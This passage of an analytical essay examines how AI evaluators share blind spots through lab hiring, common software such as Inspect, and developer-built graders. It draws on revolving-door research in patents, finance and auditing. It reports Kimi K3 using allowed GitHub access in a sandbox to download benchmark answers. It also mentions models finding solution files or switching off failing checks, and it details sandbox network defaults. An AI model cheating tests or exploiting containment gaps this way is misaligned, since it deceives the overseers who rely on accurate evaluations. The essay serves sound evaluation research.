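The defenders have the better method for judging whether friendship softens reports, which is to look at how evaluators act. Their conduct is sometimes visible, as when METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's early warning threshold, and one such case is better evidence than any number of facts about who lived with whom. But conduct can't reveal a shared blind spot, because if nobody found a fault, there is no decision about it to criticise. The critics are right that social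 ties count as evidence of shared blind spots, though they are weak evidence and don't show how many faults the friends would both miss.

Christiano's appointment led one researcher, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, to resign from Constellation, an AI safety research centre. The researcher wrote in the LessWrong discussion that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field, and that by joining the board Christiano was in effect committing himself not to discuss these companies honestly. The researcher also said that Christiano's worldview had been the biggest influence on Constellation's strategy. Another reader doubted that he was still so influential, since he seemed to have largely stopped commenting when he joined the government. That reader also thought it sensible for some people to work inside powerful institutions, even if they lose their public voice, while others stay independent.

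The prediction about honesty has not held up well so far, given what Christiano told Patel. The claim about influence matters more for shared blind spots. If many organisations take their view of AI risk from one thoughtful person, they will share that person's mistakes, even if everyone involved is honest and brave.

### Why testers hire from labs

The simplest reason to hire from developers is that few other people have the skills. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that all areas of AI safety lacked staff, and that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy and worst among senior researchers. All but one of the many people he asked favoured his going to AISI over staying in a lab. This is one man's impression, in a post that ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But it fits the work, because someone who has never trained a large model may not know whether a poor result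 reflects a weak model or a badly prepared test.

Former staff may also know where to look for problems. They may remember a good deal about faults that someone at the developer suspected but had no time to check. They are no more likely than their old colleagues to think of faults that nobody there had considered.

The earlier example of a model with 100 faults shows how much this might help. The developer and a like-minded outside tester both had trouble with the same ten hard faults, and 9% of all faults got past both of them. Suppose the tester hires someone who remembers that the developer never got round to checking five of those ten. The tester's chance of missing each of those five drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and the share of faults that both miss falls to 5.4%. An outsider who misses 30% of all faults would do just as well in the tester's place, as long as those misses are unrelated to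 the developer's.

Much of the disagreement about hiring therefore depends on whether testers can find outsiders who are that good. They probably can in hacking or biology, because both fields have experts who have never worked for an AI company. Finding such outsiders is much harder for questions such as whether a model is hiding its aims, because most people who have studied these questions did so at a developer or with a developer's models.

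Trust is another argument for hiring from labs. Developers choose who gets early access to their models, and they may prefer people they know to be competent and discreet. ARC's testing project was one of the first to get such access. Its founder had led alignment research at OpenAI and knew Anthropic's chief executive well. These ties may have helped, though in early 2023 the companies had few other groups to ask. But if access depends on personal trust, developers will tend to let in testers who think as they do, and strangers with unfamiliar ideas may never get to try those ideas.

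### The removal of Collin Burns

The US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, the government's AI tester, but the government turned him away in April 2026 after four days.

Accounts of the reason differ. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A Commerce Department official said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department decided to move in a different direction.

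Even if the Post's account is right, it is unclear whether officials feared Burns would favour Anthropic or simply distrusted anyone who had worked there. The first concern would have been reasonable, since he would have been in charge of testing his recent employer's models. Neither account suggests that anyone worried about blind spots.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency NIST, took over as acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. ABC News reported that it had not done so by November.

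In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, argued in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that unstable leadership had left CAISI unable to fulfil its mission, and he asked for the reasons for both departures (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also objected that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and CAISI had not stopped working. In July the centre and AISI had tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

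It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from losing Burns. Khanna cited reports that the White House had blocked some of the centre's publications, and a director from a lab might have been no better able to prevent that. But the centre did lose a leader who knew two of the main developers from the inside, within a week and with no successor prepared for a long stay. A ban on former lab staff would favour directors like Fall, but three months was too short to learn whether he would have led the centre to look for different faults.

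## What studies of job moves found in auditing, finance and regulation

Economists have studied job moves by patent examiners, credit analysts, government lawyers and auditors, whose work leaves better records than AI testing does. Three explanations recur in these studies.

A checker who hopes for a job may be lenient with the company that might offer it. The same hope can make a checker stricter, because employers like to hire people who have shown they are good at their work. A checker may also have come to share the industry's views, and would then reach the same judgements without the prospect of a job.

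| Explanation | Whose work the checker judges differently | When the effect should be strongest | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency in hope of a job | Likely employers' | When those employers are hiring | Worse for likely employers |
| Display of skill | Everyone's | When a job offer is a real possibility | Better |
| Shared outlook | The whole industry's | After years in the industry or close to it | Worse wherever the industry is wrong |

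### Patent examiners and credit analysts

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners can't easily pick a favoured firm's best applications.

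Patent examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, when the average success rate for applications was 63%. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how often each examiner usually granted patents and how often each firm usually received them. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21–27% less often.

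Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners favoured their future employers because they hoped for jobs there. An examiner might instead have seen a run of good applications from one firm, granted them all and then wanted to work there, so the study looked for patterns that only job hopes would produce. The examiners who later left were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might equally have found work. Their favouritism towards the future employer averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 in years of strong growth. They also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they tended to look for jobs, while examiners who stayed at the office did not.

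Together these checks make examiners' hopes of being hired the most likely explanation. They can't show whether anyone made a deal, because an examiner who only avoided annoying possible future employers would produce the same pattern in the data.

Credit analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, show a smaller effect of the same kind. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with those of other agencies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they switched jobs, but there was no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann call the effect modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

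The comparison uses the other agencies as the benchmark, so it can't detect a mistake that all the agencies make, and this weakness matters a good deal for AI.

### Lawyers who got tougher

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets, and its lawyers often leave for private firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The study judged how hard each lawyer had pursued cases by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

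Lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages in cases that involved money, but their results were otherwise similar to those of other lawyers. The difference was clearer among lawyers who went to firms specialising in SEC cases. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won damages 28% higher than those who joined a firm at the midpoint. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to a criminal prosecution and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. Firms that specialise in fighting the SEC presumably want people who know how to win such cases.

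There were also some signs of favouritism. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when their new firms already employed many SEC alumni.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC has filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so more quietly by never bringing charges, and the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but didn't charge. As an indirect check, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no difference in outcomes. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, considered another difficulty, measuring a lawyer's incentives or the quality of oversight. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research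 on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

Both effects may occur in the same people. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied analysts who rated securities backed by pools of loans. The investment banks selling those securities often hired these analysts, and tended to choose the more accurate ones. Kempf also used two separate sources of variation in an analyst's chance of such a job, and found that accuracy improved as the chance rose. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Job Rating Game* (2019), she put the improvement at 38–44% for each standard deviation increase in that chance. But in her working paper, she reports that the analysts who moved were no better than their colleagues at rating securities from their future employers.

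The patent data offer weak evidence of the same pattern. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except for patents granted to the examiners' future or likely employers. So a checker who hopes to be hired by a company may be better than average overall but still lenient with that company. However, Kempf's analysts worked in a market where investors could eventually see who had been right, and government testers may not feel that pressure.

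### Auditors who join their clients

Auditors who leave their firm often go on dealing with former colleagues, now as a client. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, compared companies with and without a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director in 1998 and 1999. Accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash received or paid, and they are "abnormal" when they differ from what a statistical model of the business predicts. Companies with a former partner reported larger abnormal accruals, which can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures.

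Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, found that companies whose executives had once worked for the audit firm were significantly more likely to get a clean opinion. In 71.3% of these cases, an auditor had gone to work for a client. In the rest, a company had hired an executive's old firm as its auditor, and the result held for these too. This is hard to explain if auditors are lenient only because they want jobs with clients. Trust between former colleagues fits the result better, although an audit firm might also be lenient to keep the client.

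Both studies compare different companies, and those that hire former auditors may be unusual in other ways. These companies could also deserve their clean opinions, since a former auditor may keep better books. The larger accruals are evidence against this explanation, but they are statistical estimates and don't prove misreporting.

Shortly after the Enron-era reforms, Geiger (2002) wrote to the SEC that he and his colleagues had also found larger discretionary accruals at companies that hired finance staff from their current auditor. They could not test whether restricting such moves would help. Former auditors who sit on the committees overseeing a company's accounts look less worrying. *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, describes a large study of these committee members and says the study should allay some of the concern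 about them. It calls the earlier research on executives mixed.

### Cultural capture

Shared outlook is the explanation closest to a shared blind spot. Its best-known version comes from the legal scholar James Kwak, who asked why American bank regulators adopted policies that banks favoured in the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gets its way by appealing to officials' self-interest. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argued that an industry can get the same result without paying or promising officials anything, if they come to share its assumptions. He called this "cultural capture" and described three ways it can happen.

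Officials may identify with the people they regulate. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man, who worked for the bank's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Regulators may also defer to people of higher standing. By the 1990s, banks wanted to calculate their safety cushions with statistical models that many regulators could not understand. The old rules were plainly crude, and famous economists supported the new approach. A regulator who couldn't judge the mathematics might reasonably trust the economists, but would then be relying on their prestige when the decision should have been based on evidence.

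Few people like disappointing an acquaintance, and officials see some people much more often than others. Early in 2011, the head of one US regulator estimated that over 90% of the outside parties in its 475 recent meetings were large institutions or corporations.

Kwak supports this with experiments from psychology and economics. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army who had been randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. These experiments make the idea plausible, but none involves a regulator's decision. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". A regulator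 who sincerely believes in free markets may have picked up the belief from bankers, or may have read economics and found it convincing.

### Telling outlook from self-interest

Studies of people who came from an industry are more useful here than studies of people who left to join it, because the prospect of a future job can't easily explain a bias that follows from a past job.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, come closest to measuring what Kwak described. They surveyed staff at two Dutch financial supervisory authorities. People who had worked in the financial sector identified with it more, and those who identified with it more performed worse at their supervisory tasks. A strong identity as a professional supervisor offset the harm. Unlike the others, this study measures the supposed cause directly, but a survey is weak evidence that working in the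 sector causes people to identify with it, or that identifying with it causes worse performance. Both authors worked at the Dutch central bank.

Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, collected the careers of 190 executives at 14 national supervisors between 2002 and 2019. By a broad definition, up to 37.2% had significant experience in finance. Bank shares fell when a supervisor appointed an executive without such experience, barely moved when the appointee came from finance, and rose when the appointee had direct links to a bank. Supervisors with more former financiers on their boards oversaw banks with thinner capital and faster growth.

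Investors evidently expected former bankers to be more lenient supervisors, and they may have been right. But Colonnello and colleagues did not observe any supervisory decisions, and their data can't distinguish a shared outlook from loyalty to old friends.

The SEC study, by contrast, found in a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases that lawyers who had come from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than the rest. This is some evidence against a lasting outlook from earlier jobs, but these lawyers had worked for law firms rather than the companies those firms defended, and may never have shared their clients' view of accounting.

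Of the studies of people who leave, the patent study best separates the explanations, because the effect doubled when the job market picked up and a shared outlook should not strengthen in that way. The credit analysts' bias towards a single company also looks more like self-interest than general sympathy with borrowers. These results show that self-interest can influence decisions without much help from culture. They don't rule out an effect of culture, because comparing examiners or agencies with each other can't reveal an outlook they all share.

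### How much carries over to AI

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), scholars' views of the revolving door vary by agency, which is a reason not to apply any single number to AI. Kempf's pattern is still a fair guess for AI testers, because their incentives are similar. Developers want to hire people who are good at breaking models, so an ambitious tester has good reason to find faults, but may search less hard at a company that has contacted them about a job.

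Checking that guess would be hard, partly because the labour market for AI testers is so small. Between 2001 and 2010, over 400 former SEC employees gave notice that they would represent someone before the agency, according to *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In AI, a tester might hope to work for any of four or five developers. A tester who was lenient towards all of them would be lenient towards nearly the whole industry, which we would also expect if the leniency came from a shared outlook.

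AI testing also has no settled standard for a correct verdict. Patent decisions can be checked against later citations, and credit ratings against defaults. But METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on how METR counted cheating that a strict tester and a lenient one could both have defended their figures. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the field has neither criteria nor institutions for certifying evaluators. Judging a tester against other testers, as the credit study did with rating agencies, would hide the errors that testers share.

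A gap among AI testers about as large as the one among patent examiners would mean, for example, that testers who later joined a developer had passed 73% of its models and other testers had passed 63%. A study would need roughly 340 separate verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. But a new frontier model gets only a handful of outside tests, many of which end without a simple pass or fail. Teams also write the test reports, whereas patent examiners decide alone.

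Kwak's theory seems to apply to AI testing better than the statistics do. He expected cultural capture to matter most where questions are complex and an agency has little capacity to study them, and both are true of AI testing. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and warn of an ideological "monoculture". These are the conditions for cultural capture, but nobody has yet shown that they change what testers find.

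### What an AI study would need

A study of favouritism would need job histories for every technical employee at a tester, including the dates when they applied to developers or began talks with them. It would also need records of who worked on each evaluation and what they concluded in their first drafts, before colleagues or the developer saw them. Researchers could then compare an employee's judgements of a future employer's models with their judgements of other models, and with colleagues' judgements of the same models. It is sensible for employees to recuse themselves from evaluating a prospective employer's models, but this would remove many of the most informative cases from the study.

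Even a perfect study of this kind would provide little evidence about blind spots, because it would measure how strict a tester is, and a strict tester can have the same blind spot as a lenient one. The model of the 100 faults depends on *which* faults each tester misses.

Researchers could test whether a developer's former safety staff share its blind spots. They could train several models to have known faults and give them, without revealing the faults, to four groups: the developer's current safety staff, its former staff, people who had worked only for other developers, and people who had never worked for one. They would need to record which faults each person found. If former staff missed the same faults as current staff more often than equally skilled outsiders did, they would share a blind spot with their old employer.

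If the overlap shrank with the years since someone left the developer, they probably learned the habit there. If people who applied to the developer but never worked there showed the same overlap, selection would be the more likely cause. A questionnaire like the Dutch one could test whether identifying with developers affects the overlap.

An experiment like this would not need a huge number of people, because each person would produce a result for every fault. The railway signalling study used 63 people, though finding 63 qualified AI testers, including some still working for a developer, would be much harder than recruiting students. People may also try harder when they know they are in an experiment. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories and mixing simulated cases into routine work, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

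The researchers would still have to think of each fault before planting it, so they would tend to leave out faults that nobody in the field has imagined. They could partly avoid this problem by using older models whose faults were discovered only after release, if they could find testers who hadn't heard about them.

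## Shared evaluation software and test methods

Testers who have never shared an employer may still use the same software, often Inspect, an evaluation framework that AISI released as open source in May 2024. An evaluation framework gives a model tasks, runs the model's actions, scores the results and keeps the log. It also comes with default settings. A poor default can be a common cause of error, skewing results in the same direction for everyone who leaves it unchanged.

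Nonprofits and companies adopted Inspect from AISI, a government institute, so its original assumptions were AISI's. That is reassuring to anyone who worries that developers shape the tests of their own models, but it does not prevent correlated failure.

### A hacking task, step by step

UK AISI's *Inspect* describes three main parts of a test: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. When the model has to run commands, the test also needs a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine what the model does. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from four competitions, uses all of these. In each puzzle the model must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, for example by breaking a weak cipher or getting into a badly protected website.

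The dataset contains the puzzles and their answers. According to Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the Inspect version leaves out one of the original 40 puzzles because of concern about its licence. It also runs the "hard" variant of each puzzle unless the tester chooses another. Anyone who runs the test with its default settings adopts these small choices.

The solver gets the model's answer to a puzzle. The simplest solver sends the model a prompt and collects the reply. A solver for a hacking task gives the model instructions and tools, such as a command line, and lets it act, look at the result and act again.

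The design of the tools can change test results. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that if a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and still report that the command succeeded. Few commands print that much, so this should rarely affect a model directly, but it could mislead a tester's script that reads the output. Inspect may also repeat a command up to twice if it takes too long. This helps if the computer was only slow, but it can cause trouble if the first attempt had already changed something, such as the number of failed logins.

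Time limits can make a model fail a task it could have completed. Meridian Labs maintains an add-on that runs Inspect's sandboxes on Modal, a cloud service. Modal shuts a sandbox down after 300 seconds by default, and the add-on raises this limit to 24 hours. Without that change, testers who never looked at the setting would have seen every model fail every task that takes longer than five minutes. A limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, can also stop a model that was close to an answer.

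UK AISI sorts sandbox restrictions into three kinds: which tools the model has, whether it can get out into the host computer, and what it can reach over a network. If the tester supplies no configuration, Inspect creates a container, an isolated Linux system run by a program called Docker, and gives it no network access. If the tester supplies a configuration, it completely replaces Inspect's, including the line that turns the network off. Docker's default then applies, which allows outgoing connections to the internet. So a tester who writes a configuration only to give the model more memory can accidentally give it internet access.

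Turning off the network restricts only the container. Inspect's web search tool runs outside the container, so a model with that tool can still search the web.

The scorer then checks the model's answer. In Inspect, it can compare the answer with the target text or use another AI model to grade it. For Cybench, the final result is the proportion of puzzles solved. Comparing text takes little compute and is consistent, but a model that found the flag on a website gets the same score as one that broke the cipher.

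Inspect also saves a log, which a tester can open in a viewer to see what happened in each puzzle. A stolen answer should be visible in the commands the model ran, but someone has to read the log to find it.

Some of these faults are more dangerous than others. A short time limit makes models look weaker than they are, so testers who share it could all declare a dangerous model safe. An open network makes models look more skilled than they are. That mistake is safer when testers are checking whether a model is too good at hacking, but worse when a company wants to know whether the model can defend its systems.

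### How Inspect spread

Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework before it tried Inspect for three months and switched. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the nonprofit had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software. It also thought that pooling work on common problems, such as secure sandboxes, made more sense than solving them separately. AISI's developers had impressed it by answering complex questions within hours and sometimes adding features overnight.

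Apollo also listed reasons against switching to Inspect. It would have less control over design decisions, the software would fit its needs less closely, new features might take longer, and moving its old tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. One design difference was that Apollo's framework had prioritized type safety, a way to catch certain programming errors before a program runs, while Inspect had not.

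The four objections did not include the risk that Apollo might come to share AISI's mistakes. Yet Apollo planned to retire its own framework and build all new tests in Inspect, so it would no longer have a separate program for checking surprising results. This was probably still the right decision for a small organisation, since maintaining two frameworks takes time that it could spend on better tests. The public bears most of the loss, because it gets fewer independent checks.

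METR's Hawk platform runs Inspect tasks. METR had earlier published the METR Task Standard, a common format for describing tasks so that other organisations could run them. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, also from METR, mentions a "METR task bridge" in Hawk, which presumably lets tasks in METR's format run under Inspect. If so, METR kept its own tasks when it adopted the shared software.

Developers have also contributed to Inspect. When AISI launched Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-made tests, in 2024, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reported that Inspect had more than 50 contributors, including other governments' institutes and frontier labs. This doesn't show that the labs use Inspect for their own pre-release tests, though people rarely contribute to software they have no use for. In June 2026 UK AISI announced that it was also open-sourcing parts of the research software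 behind its evaluations.

### Shared tasks and shared advice

A framework leaves the most important decisions to the tester. It can run a test of whether a model knows how to culture a virus, but someone has to decide that this is worth testing, write the questions and choose what counts as a pass. Testers who share tasks are therefore relying on the same decisions about what to test, what to ask and how to score the answers.

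Inspect Evals makes tests easy to share. It began with dozens of them, and Allaire wrote that a single command could run any of them against any model. The library included most of the benchmarks that developers commonly report, and one set of hacking puzzles came from Google DeepMind. So although industry got the software from government, government got some of the tests in it from industry. A new tester who starts with the library will tend to measure what developers already measure.

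Governments also share tasks with each other. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they relied partly on a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. They found the model significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). This should be treated as a single result, even though two governments reported it.

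Advice on elicitation may be the least visible thing testers share. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training to draw out a model's full ability. A tester who stops too early will underestimate the model, and two testers who follow the same advice may stop at the same point.

The main shared guide is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers automated tests of models, mostly in question-and-answer form, and leaves tests of agents to other documents. It recommends frameworks such as Inspect or Moonshot (a Singaporean tool unrelated to the Chinese company) because they reduce the errors testers make when they write everything themselves. The guide relies heavily on the work of two members, repeatedly referring readers to AISI's posts and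 a document from America's NIST for details on elicitation.

Much of the guide's advice is sound. Testers should use separate questions for improving their prompts and for the final result, so that they don't tune their prompts to the questions they report. The guide suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point. Testers should also record the settings they tried and rejected. The guide cites AISI's evidence that models succeed at more hacking tasks when they get larger budgets, which gives testers a reason not to accept a low limit.

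The guide tells testers to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published results, and to investigate large differences. The check is meant to catch problems with how a company hosts a model, which sometimes make the model perform badly. For instance, the company may have stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. However, comparing results with the developer's scores could also carry the developer's errors into an outside test.

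Comparing a score with the developer's will catch some broken set-ups. But if the developer's score is too high because the model looked up answers during the test, an outside tester who blocked the internet would get a lower, more accurate score and then look for a fault in their own set-up. If both tests had the same leak, the scores would agree and nobody would look for a fault. The guide also allows comparison with "other published evaluations", though these may come from people using the same library.

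The check is also weak because testers are supposed to run it on an exploratory set, for which the guide suggests only two to five questions. If the developer reports a score of 60% and bad hosting has cut the model's true score to 40%, the impaired model would still get at least three of five questions right about 32% of the time. A healthy model would get fewer than three right just as often. A tester would need far more questions to tell the two apart.

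### Kimi K3 finds the answers

Frontier Security, an American startup, announced on August 6, 2026, that Kimi K3 had cheated on a test of its defensive hacking skills. The startup had built the test environment with Inspect. Ticong reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) that the model examined its surroundings and found it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the solutions.

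News reports differed on who was at fault. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* reported that AISI had developed the environment. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, said the test had used Inspect's default sandbox. AISI called Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the tool. Frontier Security said it had not meant to allow internet access.

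The pattern of access helps to settle some of this. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, quotes the startup's own report, which states that the sandbox blocked most other websites. The open sites were on a list meant for software maintenance, which included two sources of software packages as well as GitHub. The usual set-ups behave differently:

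| Set-up | What the model can reach online |
|---|---|
| Inspect with Docker, no configuration from the tester | Nothing |
| Inspect with Docker, a configuration that doesn't mention the network | The whole internet |
| Cybench with Docker, after the tester acknowledges the risks | The whole internet |
| METR's Hawk at its standard level, a configuration that doesn't mention the network | Nothing |
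| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | GitHub and some package sites, but not most of the web |

Assuming that Inspect worked in August as its documentation described it in November, its generated configuration would have prevented Kimi K3 from reaching GitHub, and Docker's own default would have let it reach everything. Kimi K3 could reach GitHub but not everything, so someone must have written a list of permitted sites that included GitHub. A bug in Inspect itself is therefore an unlikely explanation.

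It is less clear who wrote the list. If Frontier Security did, the fault may not have affected anyone else. If the list came with the benchmark or a hosting service, other testers may have received it without knowing. The startup's statement that it did not intentionally enable access fits both possibilities. AISI is right that users must configure Inspect, but a ready-made test may come with someone else's configuration.

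Contradictory documentation can make this harder. In June 2026 the Cybench page in Inspect Evals gave two different defaults, first a sandbox with filtered internet access and then, further down, the unfiltered Docker sandbox. There is no evidence that Frontier Security was running Cybench, but even a careful tester using it could easily have misread the settings.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* argues that in the Kimi K3 case the test stopped measuring what it should, but the model did not escape, because it used a connection that the sandbox allowed. This description is better than calling the case an escape, because every part of the test may have worked as designed: the model had a command line, the network rules permitted GitHub, and the scorer would have received a correct flag.

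Stricter software would not necessarily have stopped Kimi K3, which only needed to download code. METR's Hawk blocks internet access unless someone opts in, and its strict level lets the person running the tests override an individual task's settings. But if that person adds GitHub to the list of allowed sites, a model can still download code from GitHub, though it can't upload any. This restriction protects against a model leaking secrets. A tester can write a narrower rule that allows only one group's files, but must anticipate the danger to do so.

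The benchmark's published answers are a problem for everyone who uses it, because a model may have been trained on them and could reproduce them even when offline. The international guide suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, but private tests are harder for other people to check.

Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed the model as well as the sandbox, suggesting that Kimi K3 lacked the internal guardrails of its rivals. To show that, the company would have to test the rival models in a sandbox with the same weakness. They might well exploit it too, since every model tested in research that AISI published in July cheated at times, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

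### How far one fault can spread

If most capable models will use a leak, one leaky test can spoil the results of everyone who runs it. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports Frontier Security's warning that most other capable models with access to a command line would use a leak. The startup based this prediction on one case and did not present another organisation's result that the leak had changed. Anyone who had kept full logs could test the prediction fairly easily by searching them for connections to GitHub and rerunning the affected tasks with the network off.

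The international guide describes several other faults that could spread in the same way. Models sometimes find solution files left in the test environment, or switch off the checks that their code fails. Bugs in the software that runs a model, or a mistake in the template that formats its prompts, can worsen its performance without an error message. If several testers rent the model from the same hosting company, one such bug could lower all their scores.

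Two testers can also use the same framework and get different results for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, if a configuration doesn't mention the network, the model is online in Inspect's Docker sandbox but offline in METR's Hawk. Such differences make the testers' results harder to compare, but they are useful for finding faults, because someone would probably investigate if a model solved far more puzzles in the first set-up than in the second.

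### The case for common tools

Sharing software helps testers, especially small ones. Allaire pointed out that agent benchmarks had been slow and complicated to set up, and that organisations which kept their versions private were duplicating work without peer review. With a common framework, a tester with three employees can work on new questions instead of rebuilding sandboxes. Other people can also rerun its tests to see whether they get the same answer, which is difficult when each tester has its own software.

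Public code also lets outsiders look for mistakes, though many may not, as the contradictory Cybench page shows. But only a few people may ever read the code of a private framework at a small nonprofit, and nobody outside would know about a bug in it.

Whether a shared framework is better can depend on the number of testers. Suppose a home-made framework has a 10% chance of containing a bug that hides a particular dangerous ability, while a shared one, which more people have checked, has a 3% chance. A single tester does better with the shared framework. But if two testers use separate home-made frameworks with independent bugs, the chance that both miss the ability is 1%, compared with 3% if they share one.

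The 1% figure for separate frameworks is probably too low. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, programmers who worked separately still made mistakes on the same inputs, and people who write evaluation frameworks have similar training and solve similar problems. If overlapping bugs raised the figure to 3%, a shared framework would be just as safe for the two testers together and better for each one individually.

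Tasks and elicitation advice benefit less from this kind of checking. If a sandbox loses part of a file, programmers can agree that it has a bug and fix it for everyone. They have no similar way to establish that a benchmark left out a model's most dangerous capability, or that everybody gave up on a prompt too soon. More users may even make such a gap harder to see, because a test that many organisations run starts to look like the standard.

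## Developers' own models as graders and auditors

A simple program can score a hacking puzzle because the puzzle has one right answer. Deciding whether a model flattered a vulnerable person or did poor work on purpose requires reading the conversation and judging it. Testing a single model can produce hundreds of conversations, so testers often use another AI model as the grader. They may also have a model invent the situation and play the user. If these models come from the developer whose model is being tested, they may share the tested model's faults and fail to flag them.

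### How one model audits another

Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of testing, in October 2025. Petri has an auditor, which plans and runs a scenario; a target, which is the model under test; and a judge, Petri's name for a grader.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one test from start to finish. A short instruction, or seed, tells the auditor to play someone who doesn't realise they are at the start of a manic episode. The tested model receives only what the auditor writes, which is a set of ordinary instructions and then a message from a user who has been up for two days and wants help to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the tested model advises the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a softer request, such as help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor retains the abandoned exchange.

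If a scenario needs tools, such as a file reader, the auditor invents them and makes up their output, so no real code runs. When the conversation ends, the grader reads every branch and gives scores from 1 to 10, citing specific messages as evidence. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers 38 ready-made dimensions to score. In the Nevada example, a typical result would be 6 for unprompted sycophancy, because the model encouraged the trip once the auditor softened the request, and 1 for awareness of the test.

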